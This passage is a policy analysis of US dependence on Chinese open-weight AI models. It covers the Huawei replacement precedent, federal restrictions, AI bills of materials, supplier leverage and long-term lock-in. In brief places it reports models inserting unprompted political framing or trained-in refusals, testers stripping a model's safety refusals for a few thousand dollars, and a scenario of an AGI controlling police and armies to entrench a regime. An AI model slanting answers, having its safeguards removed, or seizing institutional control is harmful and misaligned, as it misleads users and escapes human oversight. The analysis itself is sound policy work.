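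A Chinese model's political slant can also appear in answers to questions that aren't about China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added unprompted that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

Governments that adopt these models can also train their own politics into them. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model refused to discuss abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen. Alibaba had no obvious reason to train that refusal, so it probably came from the university. Whoever trains a model last can override many of the first developer's choices, if they know about them and care enough to change them.

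## Replacing Huawei equipment, and US plans for Chinese models

The surest way to remove behaviour trained into a model is to stop using the model. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash, fear that whole industries in the United States will one day have to stop using Chinese models. They point to Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies whose telephone equipment American carriers are still removing.

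### Fourteen years of Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE directly threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, according to the chairmen's foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security. In 2019 Geoffrey Starks, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), convened a workshop called "Find It, Fix It, Fund It", as he recalls in *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation*. The next year Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which required the FCC to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment.

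The funding took longest. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the carriers' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, so the fund could cover only 38 cents of each dollar. Congress took four years to let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), in spring 2025 the agency raised the allocation of every carrier with two million or fewer customers to its full approved cost, and gave those still working until 8 May 2026 to finish.

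Most projects missed the deadline. By mid-June, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of the 126 applications, or 42%. That was up from the 13 that the FCC had reported in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. Level 3, a larger carrier that the FCC had first turned away for lack of money, has until May 2027.

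Of the 80 carriers that sent the latest round of updates, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites.

The $5 billion the chairmen cite is an estimate of the final cost. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, though claims lag behind the work. The FCC has repaid the $3.08 billion loan with money from a sale of radio spectrum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The public still paid indirectly, since the Treasury would otherwise have kept that money.

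### How far the comparison holds

None of the carriers' four main problems would delay a switch to a new model by much. Replacing a file doesn't require climbing a tower in winter, and copying it for one company doesn't leave fewer copies for others. The delay would come from testing and approval, which could take a hospital months. If a ban gave everyone the same deadline, engineers who could do the work would be scarce, as they were for the carriers.

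Changing a model would probably cost each organisation much less than replacing Huawei equipment. The carriers' estimates average about $40 million per application, while Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, would spend €160,000 to change its model. Treating euros and dollars as equal, about 31,000 companies like Marlow would have to switch before the total reached $4.98 billion, or about 7,800 with the stricter validation that raised Marlow's cost to €640,000. Those numbers are possible in an economy as large as America's, but many adopters would pay far less, and DoorDash expects to move most of its uses almost immediately.

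A telephone network also keeps getting spare parts and software updates from its equipment maker. Marlow's copy of Qwen needs neither, so the main reason for a ban would have to be whatever training put into the weights.

Models are also replaced sooner than radios. A carrier may keep a base station for ten years or more, while Marlow's best interval for replacing its model was two years. If the government barred only new adoption of Chinese models, most of the existing ones would go out of use within a few years without anyone paying to remove them early. The chairmen's other example, the Chinese drone maker DJI, is closer to this case, because the restrictions the government introduced in December 2025 apply to new foreign-made drone models and components.

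Chinese models are harder to replace than Huawei equipment in one respect, which is that they are harder to find. A carrier can visit its sites and count the Huawei radios. The chairmen rightly say that a model is much harder to trace because it can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Cursor's customers could not have replaced the Kimi model inside Composer 2 because they didn't know it was there. Even technology companies that defend open weights, including Microsoft, concede in their open letter that modified versions are difficult to trace.

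For AI models, then, Starks's first step is harder than it was for Huawei equipment, and the second is usually easier.

### What Washington has done so far

The US government has restricted Chinese models mainly in its own offices. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force since the Department of Homeland Security's order, published on 19 October |
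| No Adversarial AI Act | Members of both parties introduced it in June 2025 |
| The House report's 12 recommendations | The chairmen published them on 20 November, and they bind nobody |
| Adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List | Officials dropped the idea in 2025 and discussed it again in July 2026, but had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October |
| Making hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
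| Supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models | Officials dropped them in 2025 |

The DeepSeek order requires 102 agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove its software, including other companies' applications built on it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order dates from late July, but the department did not publish it for almost three months (TechSpot, *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). There was no public sign that any agency had been running DeepSeek, so the order is poor evidence of how hard removal would be.

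Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that the government's reasons included servers in China and the risk that Beijing could obtain sensitive data. Those are good reasons to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's app, but weaker reasons to remove a copy of the model that runs on an American server. The order also does not cover Qwen or Kimi. Agencies will have to decide what counts as built on DeepSeek, for instance whether the Llama-based version of R1 does.

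The No Adversarial AI Act would go further by barring agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries. Agencies could seek exceptions with approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* lists research and counterterrorism as the grounds for exceptions. The chairmen's report still recommended a general federal exclusion in November 2026, seventeen months after Moolenaar introduced the bill.

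Bot Mutiny recommends barring federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models, apart from a few waivers, and keeping the models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. It also calls for a programme to build American open-weight models, a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials, and regular government testing of Chinese models.

What the rule covers will depend largely on how the government defines "high-risk" and "Chinese-developed". If "high-risk" meant direct control of equipment, Marlow's work orders would probably fall outside the rule because a dispatcher approves each one. "Chinese-developed" is harder to define because developers in different countries can each do part of a model's training. Singapore's SEA-LION 4.5 comes from a Singaporean public programme, but Alibaba did most of the training. Cursor did about three quarters of the computing behind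 Composer 2 itself.

Some of the chairmen's evidence concerns cyberattacks, a serious problem that these rules would not solve, because criminals could download the models even if American utilities were not allowed to use them. The chairmen cite an assessment that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. For an estimated $4,400, testers reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

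### The measures officials considered in July

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four restrictions on private companies that officials considered in 2025: adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making hosts accept liability for breaches, and writing supply-chain rules. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of them later left, and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the discussion.

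On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. By 15 October, it had not added any for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Three security agencies had issued an advisory in September, though, accusing six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

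A listing might achieve less than its supporters hope. The Entity List requires American companies to get a licence before they export certain goods and technology to a listed company. Axios reports that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories, but Cursor's team tested Zhipu's GLM-5 as a possible base for Composer 2 after Zhipu was listed in January 2025. A listing would probably deter cautious companies and complicate commercial deals like the one between Moonshot and Cursor, but it would not remove copies of the models that people have already downloaded.

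An outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce for the same reason, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious chokepoint, since few adopters can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. The liability rule that officials dropped in 2025 would have put pressure on these companies. But no host can prove that a model has no hidden faults, so requiring a strict guarantee would work much like a ban for customers who rent access, while companies with their own servers could keep using the model.

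The framework for testing advanced AI that the administration adopted this summer leaves the question open. It is voluntary, covers closed models before release, and explicitly avoids restricting open models that developers have already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### How an AI bill of materials would work

Software suppliers already write bills of materials, which list the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, buyers can check these lists to see which of their programs use it. The chairmen want similar lists for AI models, so that buyers can identify the models behind a product and trace their origins (IANS). A provenance standard would specify what each entry must contain.

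Suppose a utility buys Marlow's fault-report system. Marlow's bill would list Qwen3-4B as the base model and Alibaba as its developer. It would also describe the licence, the adapter, the data Marlow trained it on, and any compression. For each file of weights, it would give a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the government banned Qwen3-4B, the utility could find out within minutes that it was using the model.

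The hash can confirm only that a file is an unchanged copy. Once Marlow merges its adapter into the weights, the hash no longer matches anything Alibaba published. An auditor could compare the weights directly, which is how the similarity between Naver's image encoder and Qwen's was found in South Korea. A customer of a hosted product can't do this, because the comparison requires both sets of weights and the customer has neither.

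Distillation is even harder to detect. A model trained to imitate another's answers may have quite different weights, so an auditor comparing the weights could find no resemblance. The standard could require developers to name every model they imitated, but even an honest developer might leave some out, because text from the internet now includes a great deal of other models' writing.

A bill of materials is also reliable only if every supplier reports accurately. Hugging Face's "base_model" field is already a voluntary bill with a single line, and developers often have no reason to fill it in. If Marlow bought a model from a company that had renamed a copy of Qwen, Marlow would unknowingly pass on the wrong name. The provider of a hosted product can also switch models from week to week, which would soon make a bill written at the time of purchase out of date.

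Inspections and penalties would help with dishonest entries. The FCC has both for its Huawei programme, and in May 2026 it proposed fining a company $14,000 for refusing inspectors access to two sites. An AI regulator would need similar access to weights and training records, which many suppliers regard as their most valuable secrets.

Despite these weaknesses, a bill of materials could help, because most suppliers probably have no wish to hide their base model and have just never had to record it. Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from one if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. It would help much less against a supplier that set out to deceive, and it would not show whether the listed models were safe.

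### The case against restrictions, and who makes it

The open letter dated 24 July, eight days after Kimi K3's release, makes the broadest case against restricting open weights. Its signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Instead, they ask for public spending on computing, data and testing tools, and for laws that target unlawful copying without restricting ordinary distillation.

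The letter never mentions China, so someone could agree with all of it and still want to keep Qwen out of substations. In practice, policy on open models is difficult to separate from policy on Chinese models because the best of each are largely the same, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios. Chan thinks the administration fears "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. That explains its restraint, but it doesn't show that Chinese models are safe.

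Most of the 25 original signatories have a financial interest in open models, which the letter does not discuss. Nvidia sells processors that run open models and publishes Nemotron partly to sell more of them, Dell sells servers, and Microsoft rents out computing. Palantir sells a system built on Nemotron. Meta, Mistral, IBM and Reflection have published models or plan to, and Hugging Face depends on others publishing them. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that want cheap models. CrowdStrike is a more surprising signatory, since its own researchers found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet.

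The leading closed laboratories also have a commercial interest in a ban. If DoorDash lost its cheap Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the most likely to get its business. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An anonymous source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. This does not show which side is right, but it is a good reason to give more weight to measured switching costs than to either side's predictions.

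Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle course in which every model, wherever it came from, would have to pass tests for cybersecurity risks, biological weapons risks and loss of human control before its developer could sell it in the United States. This would work better for hosted models than for downloads, because someone who already has the weights can run the model even if its developer can't sell it.

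### Whether American models could take over

Carriers that removed Huawei's radios could buy replacements from Nokia or Ericsson, neither of which is American. An adopter that has to stop using Qwen could likewise switch to a French or Korean model, but the chairmen want an American one. They say American developers have yet to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility, and Axios also describes strong American alternatives as "limited at best". The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight models and proposes a legal safe harbour for developers who publish such models.

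The ranking that put the best American open-weight model tenth supports them, but only six of the nine models above it were Chinese. If the ranking covered only open-weight models, the other three came from neither country, so some adopters could have switched from Chinese models without settling for the tenth-best model.

A ranking gives the order of the models but not the size of the gap between them, which matters more to Marlow. Suppose Marlow handles 300 fault reports a day and an American model gets 2% more of the drafts wrong. If a dispatcher needs ten minutes to correct each one, the six extra corrections take an hour and cost about €60. Marlow's system saves €1,000 a day, so Marlow could accept that cost as long as the new model made no more of the dangerous errors.

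For jobs like Marlow's, the American models are probably good enough. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most downloaded model of its size, and federal agencies can already run both gpt-oss and Nemotron on Amazon's government cloud. But they won't suit every company, and Verint rejected gpt-oss and chose Qwen. Losing access to Chinese models would most hurt companies that need the strongest available base model, as Cursor did.

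A national programme could fund a stronger American model and release its weights. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a frontier model costs $200 million. Carriers estimated that replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost $4.98 billion, which would pay for about 25 such models. Congress would have to keep funding new models, though, because adopters would need a successor within a year or two.

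## When dependence gives a supplier lasting influence

The table compares the main cases by what a supplier or government could withhold and how quickly the user could replace it. Several replacement times are estimates.

| Case | What the user depends on | Who could withhold it | How soon the loss would hurt | How quickly the user could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash's Chinese models | The copies it holds, and later versions | Washington could ban the copies; the developers or Beijing could withhold later versions | At once under a ban, otherwise over months | Almost immediately for most uses, up to six months for one |
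| Cursor's Composer 2 | A strong base for the next version | Moonshot or Beijing | At the next version | In under four months, with SpaceX's computing |
| DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals | The copies they hold, and later versions | DeepSeek, later versions only | Over months or years | In weeks with little testing, months with proper validation |
| Singapore's SEA-LION | The next base model | Alibaba or Beijing | At the next version | Probably within months, using another developer's model |
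| South Korea's national models | Nvidia processors | Nvidia or Washington | At the next large training run | Probably over years |
| Fable 5 | Access to a hosted model | Anthropic or Washington | Within five hours | At once, where an older model was good enough |
| Llama | New versions and licences | Meta | Over months | Over months, using Qwen or Gemma |
| Huawei servers and cloud | Repairs, processors and the cloud service | Huawei or Beijing | At once for the cloud, slowly for servers | Over months for the cloud, longer for servers |
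| Huawei radios in US networks | Permission to use them, and spare parts | Washington for permission, Huawei for parts | By a legal deadline | Over more than six years, and still unfinished |

Washington and Beijing each appear in four rows. Washington has used its power in two of them, Fable 5 and the Huawei radios, while Beijing has not yet used its power in any. The slowest replacements all involve hardware.

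### Hirschman on trade and political influence

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade becomes political power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book prompted by Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. He argued that imports can strengthen a country directly, for example by supplying fuel for its army. Each government can also stop its trade, which gives it some influence over any partner that would suffer as a result.

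A country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how powerful the groups hurt by the loss would be. In the late 1930s, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied a tiny share of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have severely damaged Bulgaria with little harm to Germany. Germany didn't have to threaten to end the trade, because Bulgarian exporters already had a good reason to urge their government to stay on friendly terms.

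Airbnb's reliance on Qwen looks even more one-sided. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing, so Alibaba would lose no revenue by denying Airbnb the next version. By Hirschman's reasoning, that should make a threat to do so credible.

But Alibaba can't easily limit the threat to Airbnb. If it publishes new weights for everyone else, a company in Brazil can download them and pass a copy to Airbnb. To keep the weights from American companies, Alibaba would have to keep them from nearly everyone, and it would lose cloud customers and goodwill in countries it had no dispute with. A licence can exclude particular users, as Meta's does in the European Union, but courts have to enforce it. A supplier that wants to put pressure on one country therefore has to move from open release towards hosted access or individual agreements.

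Hirschman's point about interest groups applies better. DoorDash saves money by using Chinese models, and hosting companies earn money by running them. Both have reason to oppose American restrictions on these models, even if nobody in Beijing asks them to. This gives Beijing some narrow help, because a company that wants to keep using a cheap model for code review has no particular reason to support China on trade or Taiwan.

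In a 1978 essay about the book, Hirschman wrote that he had neglected how dependent countries respond. They often try harder to escape the relationship than the dominant country tries to keep it, because it matters more to them. South Korea's costly frontier project may be an example.

### Watching a network and cutting others off

Hirschman was writing about trade between pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is about networks that many countries share. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the others. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that wanted to work internationally could hardly avoid it.

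A government with authority over such a hub can read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

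A government can use its control of a hub only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could monitor SWIFT and cut others off from it, as long as its allies agreed. It could also monitor much of the internet, because so much traffic passed through American companies and cables, but it had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off.

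A hosted AI model fits this theory almost perfectly. The provider can record every question, its government may be able to demand the records, and the June order on Fable 5 showed that the government can shut off the service. The theory hardly applies to a model that Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, runs offline, because the developer can't see Marlow's fault reports or cut off its access.

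The theory becomes relevant again for the services that distribute and run the weights. Hugging Face logs downloads by user, and most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 rely on a hosting company. Hugging Face, Nvidia and Fireworks AI are all American. The US government may therefore be better placed than the Chinese government to watch or interrupt foreign use of Chinese open models. However, it could not reach copies that people already have, and Alibaba's ModelScope also offers the models for download.

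The internet's designers wanted a network in which no point mattered much more than any other, but by the time Farrell and Newman wrote, about 300 cables carried 97% of the traffic between continents. Open-weight models could become similarly centralised if they keep growing until only a few hosts can run them.

For now, open-weight models look more like oil, which Farrell and Newman cite as a market with too many suppliers for anyone to control from a single point. Marlow can switch to another supplier's model, and it gains much less from other companies using Qwen than a bank gains from other banks using SWIFT. Wide use of Qwen does provide shared tools and experienced engineers, but Marlow doesn't need its customers to run the same model.

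### Why coercion drives users away

Using this kind of power tends to weaken it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman, who mention this case, expect the targets of such pressure to cut themselves off from the network, build another, or try to turn the existing one against the country that controls it. After Western governments threatened to remove Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". When the United States excluded ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China's government began to seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

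An ally's departure from American networks may matter more than an adversary's. According to Farrell and Newman, Drezner has argued that American network power is most likely to end because allies defect after deciding that Washington is abusing it. European countries control some important parts of these networks and could credibly build others. The Fable 5 order affected such countries, and Zhipu soon used the order to advertise open weights.

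Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, foreign governments and startups would build on Chinese models instead, giving China "enduring influence" over standards and security. It accepts that export controls still impose costs and delays in chipmaking, but says they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

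The first part of this argument is convincing, because most organisations can't train a frontier model and have to get one from a supplier. The evidence for lasting influence is weaker. The article relies on Qwen's downloads and its 200,000 derivatives, but Llama's decline shows how quickly developers can stop building on the most popular model family.

Coercion can still work before the alternatives are ready. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist change in the short to medium term, and think states will stay in them until staying does them more harm than good. A government that needs one concession this year might reasonably accept that its target will leave the network in five years. How much the target concedes depends on what it would lose in the meantime by refusing.

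### What a supplier could extract

Suppose a large utility uses an open-weight model and its developer stops supplying new versions. The old weights keep working, but each month they fall a further $20,000 a month behind in value. The utility therefore loses $20,000 in the first month, $40,000 in the second and $480,000 in the twenty-fourth. If it stays with the old weights for 24 months, it loses

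$20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = $6.0 million

A rival developer's models are six months behind the withheld ones, and switching to them costs $600,000. The utility gains nothing by switching immediately, because its old model is still better than the rival's. After six months the two are equally good, and the utility has lost $420,000. It then pays the $600,000 to switch. Because the rival stays six months behind, the utility also loses $120,000 a month for the remaining 18 months, or $2.16 million. The total cost is $3.18 million.

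If the rival's models are level with the withheld ones, the utility switches immediately and loses only the $600,000.

These totals are the most that the utility would concede to get the new versions back. The calculation assumes that the utility could install them for free, trusts the supplier to deliver them, and has no other way to use them, such as an API. It also ignores interest and, unlike the earlier estimate for Marlow, assumes that the rival never catches up.

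In general, with a switching cost of *S*, a rival *D* months behind and a loss that grows by *h* each month, the utility's cost over *T* months is

*S* + *h* × [*D*(*D* + 1)/2 + *D*(*T* − *D*)]

if it switches after *D* months. The table varies the rival's delay and shows what happens if switching costs twice as much.

| How far behind the rival is | Total if switching costs $600,000 | Total if switching costs $1.2 million |
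|---|---|---|
| Level | $0.60 million | $1.20 million |
| 3 months | $1.98 million | $2.58 million |
| 6 months | $3.18 million | $3.78 million |
| 12 months | $5.04 million | $5.64 million |

When a rival is six months behind, doubling the switching cost adds $600,000 to the supplier's leverage, while doubling the delay adds $1.86 million. Even if switching were free, the delay would cost the utility $2.58 million.

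Switching costs matter more where approval is expensive. A hospital that would have to spend $3 million validating a new model would lose more from the switch than from the six-month delay. Switching costs also matter more when new versions add little. If the monthly loss from keeping the old weights grew by only $2,000 each month, the utility would lose $600,000 over the two years, which is the most a supplier could extract from it. Many fault-sorting and summarising systems are probably closer to this case. Suppliers have the most leverage over users who always need the newest model, such as security teams and coding companies.

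### When several rivals fall under one government

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a way to estimate the delay when several substitutes are possible. Commey asks whether withholding a dangerous model slows attackers more than defenders, but the same mathematics applies to a utility waiting for a substitute. In this method, each route to a substitute succeeds at a constant monthly rate, and the rates of independent routes add up. If a developer's rate is λ per month, the average wait for that developer's substitute is 1/λ months.

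Suppose four developers might each publish a substitute, with an average wait of 24 months for each. Their combined rate is 4/24 per month, so the first substitute arrives after six months on average. If three of them are Chinese and Beijing forbids all three to publish, only one developer remains and the average wait rises to 24 months. If the waits were exactly these averages and the substitute stayed equally far behind, the utility's maximum concession would rise from $3.18 million to $6.0 million. The utility would then do better to keep the old weights for the whole period than to wait for the substitute.

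Commey assumes that the routes are independent, which rules out a shock that hits several at once. An export dispute with China would be such a shock, so all the Chinese developers DoorDash relies on would count as one route.

Commey's main conclusion is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one. China would therefore have the most leverage over countries that can't get good American models, whether because of sanctions, price or export controls. Each American restriction on a third country removes one of that country's alternatives to China. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to avoid the problem by working with both American and Chinese systems while building its own capacity in selected areas such as applications and industrial data.

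### Could the influence last for decades?

A supplier with a six-month lead must renew its leverage with every release, which would be difficult, judging by how quickly leading models lose share on OpenRouter. Migration is also getting cheaper, but the utility example suggests that this reduces leverage less than having another good supplier would.

The number of good suppliers could fall, because few companies could spend billions of dollars on a model they give away. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. If the cost doubles every year, a frontier open-weight model that costs $200 million today will cost $6.4 billion in five years. At the higher rate, it will cost more than $100 billion.

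Followers can spend much less than leaders, however. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, says Chinese companies spend less than 10% as much on training as the top American companies and are six to nine months behind them (quoted in Kotasthane et al.). Part of the saving may come from distilling the leaders' models. A leader that withheld its model completely, instead of selling access through an API, would make distillation harder and could extend its lead, but it would lose most of its customers.

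A shared standard can last much longer than a supplier's lead, as the QWERTY keyboard layout has, but it doesn't help the supplier make threats if rivals can use it too. A standard gives its author more power if only one company can supply the software that follows it.

The software around a model may be becoming more important than the model itself. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a Mozilla report that profits are moving to the "harness", the software that controls what an AI agent can see, remember and do. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by tying their harnesses closely to their models. Open weights wouldn't prevent this kind of lock-in, because a company could download a new model in an afternoon and still struggle to leave a harness that holds three years of its agents' memories and the passwords to all its systems.

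Inherited behaviour could also outlast the supplier's lead, depending on how much of it carries over from one generation of models to the next. If developers replace their models once a year and 80% of the behaviour survives each replacement, 11% remains after ten years. If 99% survives, 74% remains after thirty years. Nobody has measured this survival rate over many generations, but it is probably higher for subtle behaviours than for conspicuous refusals.

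A supplier's influence over how people use AI might last for decades, but the supplier would probably find it hard to keep making threats for that long. Hardware is the most likely exception, because a country that bought its data centres, networks and training from one supplier could take more than a decade to replace them all.

### The stronger sense of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much larger than an expensive change of supplier. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. His main worry is value lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of the book but disputes this part. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he defines the term as a time "when the values that control actions stop changing".

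Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in more precisely in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can still change within a much narrower range.

They also describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could make an institution almost permanent. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) summarises the steps. A dominant government trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the army and police. The government stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places and, as the working systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

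Storing the weights lets Marlow decide when to change models, and Marlow can delete its copy. In this scenario, stored weights similarly protect a regime from anyone who wants change, but the country's citizens can't delete the regime's copy.

For dependence on a model family to give its supplier lasting influence, the models would have to run institutions with real power, such as courts, police or armies. Using Qwen to sort fault reports would not be enough, no matter how many companies did it. Later models would also have to keep the same values, and anyone who wanted different values would have to be too weak to replace them. Finally, other countries would have to be unable to interfere, either because one power dominated the world or because defence had become much easier than attack.

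The cases in the table are far from meeting these conditions. Riedel's earlier definition, in *What is lock-in?*, is even more demanding because it requires an AGI to be the world's single highest decision-maker and to have values that don't change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats as contentious MacAskill's underlying claim that history starts out flexible and later becomes rigid.

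But a small advantage might grow into one that meets these conditions. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. A model supplier could similarly use a temporary lead to obtain exclusive hosting contracts or control of a country's data centres. For this to work, each concession would have to protect the supplier's position for longer than rivals needed to catch up. That seems unlikely with rivals six months behind and users free to keep their old weights.

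Lasting influence for a supplier would be more plausible if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead kept widening. Forethought thinks such an "intelligence explosion" could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. But a developer in that position would have a strong reason to stop publishing its weights. Users would then depend on its hosted models, if it offered any.

Open weights make it harder for one power to dominate, because they spread capable models among many groups with different values. But they also give any government a model that no foreign supplier can switch off. A dictatorship that fine-tuned DeepSeek to run its police would not need Beijing's permission to keep using it, and the dictatorship would hold the lasting influence.

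MacAskill also asks how contingent an outcome is, meaning whether it would have happened anyway. If Alibaba had never published Qwen, most Qwen users would probably have built much the same systems on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Fewer of those systems would repeat the Chinese government's account of Taiwan, but American export law would cover more of them.
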